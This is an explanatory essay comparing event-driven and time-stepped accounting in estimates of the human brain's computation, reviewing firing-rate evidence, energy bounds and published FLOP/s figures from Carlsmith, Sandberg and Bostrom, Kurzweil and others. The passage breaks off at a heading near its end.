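# Event-driven and time-stepped accounting in estimates of the brain's computation

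## What is counted, and why the totals differ

An estimate of the brain's computation is the number of arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used these estimates to guess when hardware would match the human brain. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) collects a set of simple estimates that range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and more detailed estimates go far higher.

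Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about which biological details matter, and some comes from how computation is counted. An estimate can count computation at a connection between two brain cells only when a signal arrives there, or at every tick of a simulation's clock. At commonly used settings, the second method gives a total a thousand to ten thousand times larger than the first for the same brain.

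### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. It receives most signals through its branching dendrites and sends its own along a projection called the axon, which is often long. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. If this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond, in a pulse called a spike. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

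The spike travels down the axon to synapses, where the axon meets other neurons. There it can trigger the release of a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and raises or lowers the receiving neuron's membrane potential. The expected size of this effect is the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons. One spike reaches thousands of synapses, so the useful unit for accounting is the synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

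### Operations per unit of activity

In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith calls the approach discussed here the mechanistic method. The estimator identifies the biological processes that matter to the brain's performance, estimates how many operations it takes to model one unit of each, and multiplies by the amount of activity. The operations are FLOPs, which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of two floating-point numbers (numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. The claim is only that a machine with the estimated FLOP/s would be fast enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. It doesn't require neurons to do floating-point arithmetic.

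In the simplest accounting for synapses, each arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. This addition counts as one FLOP, so the budget in FLOP/s equals the number of synaptic events per second.

A simulation usually solves the differential equation for a neuron's membrane potential by advancing time in small steps and recomputing the variables at each one. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, give 0.1 ms as the typical time step, written Δt. They distinguish time-driven updates, which a program computes for every synapse at every step, from event-driven updates, which it computes only when something happens at that synapse.

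There are three ways to count the operations. An event-driven count includes only operations for synaptic events. A time-stepped count includes operations for every synapse and every neuron at every step. A mixed count includes operations for every neuron at every step, but for synapses only when events occur. Some widely studied simulation algorithms for spiking networks already work this way.

### How many neurons and synapses

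The neuron count is the most certain number in these estimates. Carlsmith rounds it to 100 billion (10¹¹) and cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion in adult male brains.

Synapses are harder to count because they are only a few hundred nanometres across, which requires an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and the total at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. For the neocortex alone, the folded outer sheet of the brain, a 2001 study by Tang and colleagues found an average of 1.64 × 10¹⁴ in five young men. The tissue densities in Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ for the same region, or 17,500 synapses per neuron, which is above the usual range.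 These two figures differ by a factor of two, even though the neocortex is the best-studied part of the brain. The difference affects the absolute totals but not the comparison between counting rules, because both rules multiply by the same number of synapses.

### How often neurons fire

The firing rate does not drop out, and it is the weakest of the biological inputs.

Individual neurons can fire above 100 Hz for short periods, but their average rates are far lower. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* pools electrode recordings of 1,854 units (single neurons and small clusters) from people playing spatial memory games, and reports a median rate of 2.0 Hz. The number of synaptic events depends on the mean rate, which is higher than the median because the rates are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of fast cells. In the hippocampus, the median was 1.6 Hz and the quartiles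 were 0.6 and 4.7 Hz. A log-normal distribution with those quartiles has a mean of about 5 Hz.

Recordings like these probably overstate average firing rates. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes the older method, in which an experimenter slowly advanced a metal electrode through the cortex until it picked up vigorous spiking. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of the tip, so the need to search implies that most were quiet. Shoham and colleagues (2005) estimated that more than 90% of neurons are silent, and AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* therefore treats many recorded averages as about ten times too high. Modern probes are inserted without searching for active neurons, but software still has to sort the recorded spikes by neuron. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (Suárez-Barrera, Bayones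 and colleagues, 2025) shows how standard sorting methods merge several neurons into what looks like one fast-firing neuron, or miss neurons that rarely fire.

Energy use provides a check that doesn't require electrodes, and Lennie's paper is the standard version. The unit is ATP, the molecule that cells break down for energy. Scans show that human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, that is 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute. Roughly half runs the pumps that carry sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Of that half, keeping all the neurons and their support cells at resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ ATP per minute, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

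For the cost of one spike, Lennie took a detailed budget that David Attwell and Simon Laughlin had made for rat neurons and scaled it to the human cell, with its longer axon and greater number of synapses. The pumping comes to 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP. With 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex:

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

(Lennie's full cost per spike is 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, and AI Impacts took the smaller figure for a slip. It looks deliberate. The smaller figure leaves out the cost of releasing and recycling the chemical messenger, which the pump budget does not pay for.)

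The 0.16 Hz estimate is sensitive to modest changes in its inputs because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps take 40% of cortical energy instead of 50%, the rate falls to 0.02 Hz, and at 60% it rises to 0.30 Hz. The upper limit is more reliable. When Lennie set several parameters at once to values that understate the energy spikes use, the rate reached only 0.94 Hz. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts similarly argues that even if essentially all the energy went to signalling, the estimate would be too low by only a factor of eight. The limit could still be wrong if the scaling from rat to human is wrong, and AI Impacts says it is unsure about that scaling.

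The bound also covers only the cortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts extends it to the whole brain by assuming that energy use scales with volume times spike rate, and gets 0.29 Hz. That assumption is shaky because, by Lennie's figures, most of the cortex's energy use does not depend on spikes. AI Impacts gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives most weight to the metabolic evidence and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz.

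Newer measurements give higher firing rates. In juxtacellular recording, a glass pipette sits against one cell whether or not that cell is active, which removes the bias towards fast-firing cells. Levenstein and Okun review a mouse dataset of this kind in which only 14 of 106 neurons were silent, meaning they fired below 0.01 Hz. They conclude that the "missing 90%" is not a problem, because most neurons fire slowly rather than not at all. About a quarter of the cells fired faster than 10 Hz. They fit the active cells' rates with a gamma distribution, whose mean is the product of its two parameters, 0.38 and 22.3. The mean rate is therefore about 8.5 Hz for the active cells and a little over 7 Hz with the silent ones included, around 45 times Lennie's figure for humans.

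Some of that gap is probably a real difference between species. Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while a gram of human cortex uses a third as much glucose, so human neurons should fire less often. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, a recent simulation paper, cites a review of the conflicting methods that favored long-tailed distributions of firing rates with a peak just below 1 Hz. Such a distribution can still have a mean of several Hz. A range of 0.1 to 1 Hz is reasonable if the energy argument holds, but the recordings make it hard to rule out a rate closer to 5 Hz.

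Energy constrains the number of synaptic events more directly than it constrains the firing rate. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes 10 watts of brain power, 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, and 10⁻¹⁴ joules per synaptic event (a tenth of a volt times a tenth of a nanoampere for a millisecond), and solves for a rate of 1 Hz. With 10³ synapses per neuron, the rate would be 10 Hz, but the total is 10¹⁵ events per second either way. An estimator therefore can't freely combine a high synapse count with a high firing rate. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second has the same upper limit, and AI Impacts gets 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴.

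AI Impacts notes that the average firing rate across neurons equals the average across synapses only if fast neurons have as many synapses as slow ones. In the mouse data, the slower half of the cells produced 4.1% of the spikes, so the event total depends heavily on how many synapses the fast minority has.

### The ratio between the two counts

Suppose a simulation with time step Δt has N synapses, each receiving r events per second on average, and each counted update takes c FLOPs under both event-driven and time-stepped accounting.

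- Event-driven count: N × r × c FLOP/s
- Time-stepped count: N × (1/Δt) × c FLOP/s
- Time-stepped divided by event-driven: 1/(r × Δt)

N and c cancel in the ratio of the time-stepped total to the event-driven total, leaving the average number of clock steps between one spike and the next at a given synapse. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues calculate that at 3 spikes per second and a step of 0.1 ms, about 3,000 steps separate two spikes. Zhou and colleagues use the reciprocal. At 1 Hz and a time scale of 1 ms, they give a duty cycle of one in a thousand and describe the brain's spiking as 99.9% sparse.

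Suppose there are 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and the time step is 1 ms. Event-driven accounting counts each spike arriving at a synapse, which gives 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. Time-stepped accounting counts every synapse at each of the 1,000 steps in a second, which gives 10¹⁷ synapse-steps. At one FLOP per event or synapse-step, the totals are 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second total is 1,000 times larger because it includes the 999 of every 1,000 synapse-steps in which no spike arrives.

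The ratio for other settings is:

| Average firing rate | Δt = 0.1 ms | Δt = 1 ms | Δt = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 Hz | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 Hz | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The table assumes that an event and a time step take the same number of FLOPs, but an estimator could assign more to an event. If an event takes ten FLOPs and an idle step takes one, every entry in the table shrinks tenfold. For the two totals to match with events at 1 Hz and steps of 1 ms, an event would have to take a thousand times as many FLOPs as a step.

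Biological arguments usually change the estimates by a factor of about a thousand at most. Kurzweil, for example, allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event in one of his estimates to cover non-linear interactions in the dendrites. Lowering the assumed firing rate from 10 Hz to 0.1 Hz and the time step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms also raises the ratio of time steps to spikes a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, without any new assumption about what dendrites compute.

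Many older estimates obscure the difference between event-driven and time-stepped counting because they assume firing rates near 100 Hz, which the energy figures make very unlikely. At 100 Hz, with a 10 ms step, both methods give the same total. Kurzweil's 2005 figure of about 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions per second, which Carlsmith quotes, comes from 10¹⁴ connections and a "reset time" of five milliseconds. This counts each synapse 200 times a second, which is a clock rate, although the figure looks like an estimate of activity.

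A new measurement of the firing rate would change only the event-driven total. The step size is a modelling choice, and changing it affects only the time-stepped total. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues cite 0.1 ms as the usual step for solving the neuron equations, while Zhou and colleagues choose 1 ms based on the response time of a synapse. Using 0.1 ms instead of 1 ms multiplies the time-stepped total by ten.

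## The case for charging only for spikes

The argument for an event-driven count starts from a sum. In a simple model of a neuron, its synapses change its membrane potential during one tick of the simulation clock by

ΔV = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

K is the fan-in, the number of input synapses on the neuron. Each w is a synaptic weight, and each s is 1 if a spike arrived at that synapse during the tick and 0 if none did. Multiplying a weight by 1 leaves it unchanged, so an arriving spike requires one addition. A synapse that received no spike adds 0 to the sum.

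If a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and a tick lasts 1 ms, then about ten of the 10,000 terms are non-zero in an average tick. Within this model, a program that adds up only those ten weights gets exactly the same voltage as one that works through all 10,000 terms.

Carlsmith extends this to the whole brain with what he calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption", that an estimate needs no FLOPs for the times when a synapse could have received a spike but didn't. Artificial neural networks have a similar problem, because most hardware carries out multiplications even when the input is zero. He cites a white paper from the chip company Cerebras, according to which 50 to 98% of multiplications are wasted. He thinks this is "more like an engineering challenge than a fundamental feature of the brain's task-performance". If he is right, most of the FLOPs in a time-stepped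 count of the brain's synapses are unnecessary in the same way.

He makes the assumption only for simple models in which the synaptic weight stays fixed between spikes, and he budgets for learning separately. He also warns that if the assumption is wrong, the budget could rise by a few orders of magnitude. In an appendix on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he gives about a 20% chance that one kind of brain model would need 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. One of his two main reasons is that important changes might happen at synapses at every time step, with no way to simplify them.

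### What one synaptic event costs

For synaptic transmission, Carlsmith multiplies his estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second by 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The event rate and the FLOPs per event each account for two of the four orders of magnitude in that range.

The 1 is the single addition described above. Modelling neurons by their firing rates gives a similar figure. Many artificial networks multiply a neuron's firing rate by the weight and then add the result, which takes two FLOPs. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so each spike probably accounts for fewer than two. The addition also needs little precision. Estimates he collects put the membrane potential at 6 to 7 bits of resolution and the information stored at a synapse at between a fraction of a bit and about 5 bits. He guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas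 a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

The figure of 100 FLOPs has a weaker basis. It covers the 40 FLOPs that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows for the shape of a synapse's response, and the rest allows for whatever the simple model leaves out. For example, the model omits that a spike releases the chemical messenger only with some probability. Carlsmith guesses that this adds little, because the probabilities seem to follow a simple distribution that a computer can sample with little computation, and many network models leave the randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

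The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives a best guess of 10 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*. He suggests that a synapse might set its effect on the receiving cell according to recent spikes, ion concentrations and the mix of other chemicals present, so it could have dozens of distinct internal states. He would find thousands of FLOPs very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy.

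Marblestone also explains why a complicated synapse doesn't necessarily need much computation. Many processes may influence a synaptic weight, but if they adjust it slowly, they require little computation per millisecond. For example, an adjustment that takes ten FLOPs once a minute adds about 0.17 FLOP/s to a synapse, while spike events add 1 to 100 FLOP/s at a firing rate of 1 Hz. He expects larger increases to come from computation that a synapse has to do roughly every time a spike arrives, which an event-driven count can include by assigning more FLOPs to each event. He allows that slow processes could still need a lot of computation if there were enough of them, interacting in complex enough ways.

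### Pearlmutter's reasons

Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, was comfortable using synaptic events as the basis for estimating the brain's computation, apart from learning. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, he thought each event involved more than the single addition. Timing matters at a synapse, and the probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter depends on recent spikes there. But he thought a synapse probably stores very little information, so tracking this history shouldn't take many operations. He called 100 full-precision FLOPs per event pretty pessimistic and thought 1 to 100 low-precision ones was about right.

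He would double the total to account for learning, because backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, takes roughly that much more compute than running the network without training it. With 100 FLOPs per event and Carlsmith's event range, the doubled total is 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expected firing decisions to add a negligible amount because neurons are far fewer than synapses, though that depends on how often each neuron's decision has to be computed.

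These are informed intuitions, and Pearlmutter himself said that nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs. They also bear more on how much computation a spike requires than on how much is required between spikes. A synapse with a small memory takes little computation to update, whether at each spike or at each time step, but there are a thousand times as many time steps as spikes.

### Earlier counts and their inputs

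Event-driven counting is much older than the name "sparse FLOPs assumption". Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. He then checked the result against the brain's energy use. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and impulses jump from gap to gap. He calculated that each jump uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a brain with 10 watts available can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

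To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. People recognise an image in about 100 ms, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, over a path of perhaps 100 mm. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to one synapse operation. This step is the shakiest because it counts only the synapses along a single chain of neurons and ignores the branches, through which one spike reaches thousands of others. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses would need ten metres of axon. His third estimate, scaled up from the computation in the retina, was only 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

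The engineer Carver Mead did almost the same multiplication a year later. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, he writes that a pulse arrives at each synapse about ten times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ "complex operations" per second. As Carlsmith quotes it, the paper also gives 10¹⁶ synapses, but that would make the total 10¹⁷. The synapse count is probably wrong. Mead also says that the brain uses a few watts and is a billion times more efficient than a microprocessor that does 10 million operations per second on one watt. These figures imply a few times 10¹⁶ operations per second.

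Two later estimates use lower inputs. Max Tegmark (2017) assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, firing once per second, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though he adds that many complications are poorly understood. Jacob Cannell assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate of about 1 Hz and one low-precision operation per event, which gives 10¹⁴ operations per second.

AI Impacts counts the same events but treats them as communication. Its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from a benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network by following its links. A spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. The result, which excludes arithmetic, is meant as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts it to 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, using existing computers' ratio of one trillion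 FLOPS to 1.9 billion TEPS, or more than 500 FLOPs per synaptic event. That ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers, so it is poor evidence about what a synapse needs.

The TEPS page contains a good argument for counting spikes, in a footnote about whether a spike carries more information than a followed link. If a neuron can fire at twice as many distinguishable moments, each spike carries only one more bit. Going from a 1 ms clock to a 0.1 ms clock therefore adds at most about 3.3 bits per spike, but multiplies a time-stepped count by ten. However, the argument only covers the information a neuron sends, and the receiving neuron might still need more computation to use the finer timing.

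The table compares these estimates with Nick Bostrom's (1998) and Robert Freitas's (1996), which mark the ends of the range of simple estimates. The last column shows each total recalculated for 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, keeping each estimate's original figure for computation per event.

| Estimate | Synapses | Average rate | Charge per event | Published total per second | Total at 10¹⁴ events per second |
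|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 Hz | 5 bits, counted as operations | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 Hz | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Mead | 10¹⁵ (corrected) | 10 Hz | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 Hz | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Cannell | 10¹⁴ | 1 Hz | 1 operation | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| AI Impacts | 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1–2 Hz | 1 link | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
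| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 Hz | 1 bit, in 64-bit words | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 Hz | 1–100 FLOPs | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |

Merkle's total is a hundred times Cannell's because Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses and a firing rate ten times as high. None of the difference comes from method. Freitas and Cannell assume the same number of events, but Freitas counts every 64 events as one operation. Bostrom's total is high mainly because of the 100 Hz firing rate.

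The similar totals are therefore weak support for event-driven counting. As Carlsmith points out, these estimates share an approach, and if it is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply an energy limit of about 10¹⁵ events per second, which also rules out the higher inputs. Merkle's 10¹⁶ is five times the maximum from his own energy calculation.

### Sarpeshkar's estimate

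Sarpeshkar's 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics* has the most thoroughly event-driven estimate. It includes the synapse's changing response, learning and firing decisions, but counts the computation for all of them per spike. He assumes 240 trillion synapses at an average of 5 Hz, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. His total, which he presents as a lower bound, is 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 50 FLOPs per event. Of these, 40 are for the synapse's response and about ten are for multiplication and learning.

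The response is the current that flows into the receiving neuron as channels at the synapse open and close, over about 20 ms. Its shape matters because the effects of spikes that arrive close together have to add up properly. Neither Carlsmith nor Marblestone was sure how Sarpeshkar arrived at 40 FLOPs. The figure equals two FLOPs per millisecond for 20 ms, so it may come from a small time-stepped calculation that starts when a spike arrives and stops when the current has died away. At 5 Hz, this calculation would run for about a tenth of the time. Marblestone expected that a model could simplify the response or leave it out, since the model may not need the exact shape or have to recompute it every time.

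Firing decisions add little to the total, because Sarpeshkar counts them only once per output spike. 10¹¹ neurons firing at 5 Hz produce 5 × 10¹¹ output spikes per second. Even at 1,000 FLOPs per decision, firing decisions would add 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than 1% of the total.

At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same method gives 1.2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar's estimate is high for an event-driven one partly because he assumes a high firing rate and partly because he counts more operations per synaptic event. At 10¹⁴ events per second, his estimate would be 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, fifty times the estimates that count one operation per event.

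The choice of counting rule also affects claims about the brain's efficiency. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, estimates that the brain uses about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) per FLOP. At 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that comes to 12 watts, a plausible power for a brain. If he had counted the same 50 FLOPs every millisecond instead of at every spike, his estimate of the brain's efficiency would have been 200 times higher for the same energy use.

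### What has to be true of a silent synapse

The event-driven count is correct for the simple sum at the start of this section, where a synapse is only a stored number. But real synapses change between spikes. The current Sarpeshkar describes keeps flowing after the spike, and the release probability Pearlmutter describes depends on how recently other spikes arrived. Neither change alone makes the count wrong. The current dies away, so the estimator can count all the computation for it when the spike arrives. A program can wait until the next spike to update the release probability, provided it can calculate the new value from the time that has passed.

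Counting only spikes therefore assumes that nothing the brain's tasks depend on has to be computed at a synapse while no spike is arriving. The synapse can still change during that time. The assumption would fail if a change affected the neuron before the next spike and the program couldn't have worked it out in advance. It would also fail if the change were so irregular that the program had to follow it step by step to find the synapse's state when the next spike arrived.

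## The case for charging every synapse at every time step

Besides the fading current and the shifting release probability, a silent synapse changes as calcium left over from earlier spikes drains away and the proteins inside it act on one another. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, count about 200 chemical species involved in changes to synaptic strength. They also describe chemical processes inside neurons that take from less than a millisecond to weeks.

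The case for a time-stepped count rests on not knowing which of these changes matter. Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that the builders would need a full description of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but wouldn't need to understand the brain as a whole. If they don't know what a change is for, though, they have no good reason to leave it out.

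Synaptic changes are hardest to skip when they depend on the rest of the neuron. In simple models, a programmer can separate the equations for firing from the equations for synaptic change. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that this is difficult in realistic models, where membrane potential, calcium and the flow of ions at a synapse interact. Even when a synapse is silent, input from thousands of other synapses changes the voltage of the membrane around it. If that voltage alters the synapse, a program can't calculate the synapse's next state from that synapse's spike history alone. It also has to track the voltage, and the simplest safe way to do that is to update the synapse at every time step.

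Overcounting is also the safer error, because Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough. A budget that includes an irrelevant process is still sufficient, but leaving out a process that matters may make it too small. Some people who build detailed models prefer to include more, too. Yamazaki, a researcher on a simulation of mouse cortex, told the Allen Institute, "God is in the details, so in the biophysically detailed models, I believe." This is a belief rather than a finding, but nobody has yet shown which details a brain model can do without.

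### Sandberg and Bostrom's table

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which an emulation might work, and give a processing total for eight of them. Each total is the number of entities in the model times the FLOPs per entity times the number of time steps per second. The calculation does not use firing rates. The last column of the table below shows the product of their inputs.

| Level of detail | Entities | FLOPs per entity | Steps per second | Printed total (FLOP/s) | Product of the inputs |
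|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁶ state variables in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ per ms per compartment | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10²¹ to 10²³ |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome (proteins) | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
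| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's total for a spiking network, 10¹⁸ FLOPS, should be 10¹⁹ given its inputs (10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³). Others have repeated the lower number, including AI Impacts (2015), which gives 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS as the estimates for the three levels that participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible.

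The choice of counting rule matters more than the slip. With the same 10¹⁵ connections and 10 FLOPs each, an event-driven count at 1 Hz gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the corrected total. A factor of a thousand adds about 11 years to Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast of when the hardware will be affordable on their trend for supercomputers, and 19 years on their trend for ordinary computers. They say that exact numbers aren't necessary because another factor of ten adds only about five years. They expected a million dollars to buy enough supercomputing power to run the spiking network by 2019. By the same method, the date is about 2012 for the event-driven total and about 2023 for the corrected time-stepped total.

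Sandberg and Bostrom chose the step size mainly because of spike timing. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which spikes arrive, with a precision better than 5 ms. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think it is probably conservative to assume that an emulation needs a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms. Ion channels open in about 0.1 ms, which points to the 10⁴ steps per second in the more detailed rows. This evidence supports the time-stepped count less strongly than it seems to. A model may need precise spike arrival times, but a program can record those to the nearest 0.1 ms without recomputing the synapse 10,000 times a second. A synapse's interaction with membrane voltage is a much better reason to recompute it when it is silent.

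The electrophysiology row is also ambiguous. A compartment is a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage. If each of the 10¹⁵ compartments takes 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, as the table's label states, the total is 10²¹ FLOP/s. Counting 1,000 FLOPs per compartment at each 0.1 ms step gives the printed 10²², and also multiplying by the number of state variables, as in the rows below, gives 10²³.

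An appendix to the same work contains a related error. It multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ compartments and by the 1,200 FLOPs needed for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close during a spike, to get 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But Sandberg and Bostrom's own table of neuron models lists 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

A 2006 simulation that they describe allows a rough check of the printed figure of 10²² FLOP/s. It had 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. Most of the computing load came from the synapses, each of which had three state variables. A machine with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is about 6 million FLOPs per synapse per simulated second, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹⁵ synapses, which is close to the printed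 figure. The check is rough because programs rarely reach a machine's nominal speed, and because this program could have used far more computation than the model required.

### Markram's molecular simulation

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind the Blue Brain Project, has probably given the largest estimate for a brain simulation in any recent talk. Carlsmith reports that Markram estimated in a 2018 video that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Markram used a count of 10¹⁵ synapses. If synapses accounted for the whole total, each would need 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of four of the V100 graphics processors that Carlsmith uses for comparison.

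This calculation concerns molecules, which move and react whether or not a spike arrives. Its result is near Sandberg and Bostrom's 10³⁰ for the distribution of protein complexes, eleven orders of magnitude above the corrected total for a spiking network. It therefore can't support a time-stepped count for a synapse that the model represents by a weight and a few other variables. Markram's own estimate for a very detailed, but not molecular, simulation was far lower, at about 10¹⁸ operations per second, as the journalist Mitchell Waldrop reported in 2012.

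### Older estimates that count clock ticks

Kurzweil's well-known 1999 and 2005 estimates both count time steps. The 2005 estimate assumes a 5 ms reset time, which gives each connection 200 calculations per second. The 1999 estimate uses the same rate, probably for the same reason, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A reset time limits how often a connection can transmit, so 200 is the maximum number of transmissions per second. At an average rate of 1 Hz, a connection transmits in only one of those 200 time steps.

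Kurzweil calls the 2005 result "synaptic transactions", so he may have thought of them as real events. If so, his estimate is event-driven, but it assumes an average firing rate of 200 Hz, which the brain's energy supply rules out. His upper figure of 10¹⁹ calculations per second includes his allowance of 1,000 calculations for the dendrites even for time steps without a spike. The same allowance applied only to real events at 1 Hz would give a total of 10¹⁷.

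John Fiala's 2007 estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom list in their appendix, counts data moved instead of arithmetic. Each synapse has a 128-bit record: 48 bits to identify the synapse, 72 to identify the two neurons it joins, and 8 for its state. The program goes through all the records every 10 ms, which comes to 256,000 terabytes per second. (This figure and Fiala's memory total both fit 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses; the listed 10¹⁴ would give only 160,000 terabytes per second.) Fifteen of the sixteen bytes in each record are addresses, which stay the same unless the wiring changes. Moving only the state byte at each step would cut the traffic to 16,000 terabytes per second, even if silent synapses were still updated.

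Alan Dix's 2005 estimate is the clearest example of counting every synapse at every time step. He multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons by 10,000 synaptic operations per neuron per cycle and 100 cycles per second, where a cycle is a fixed time step, to get 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. His total matches Merkle's and Mead's, which use firing rates, but only because he assumes fewer neurons and cycles ten times as frequent as their spikes.

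### The 2025 emulation report

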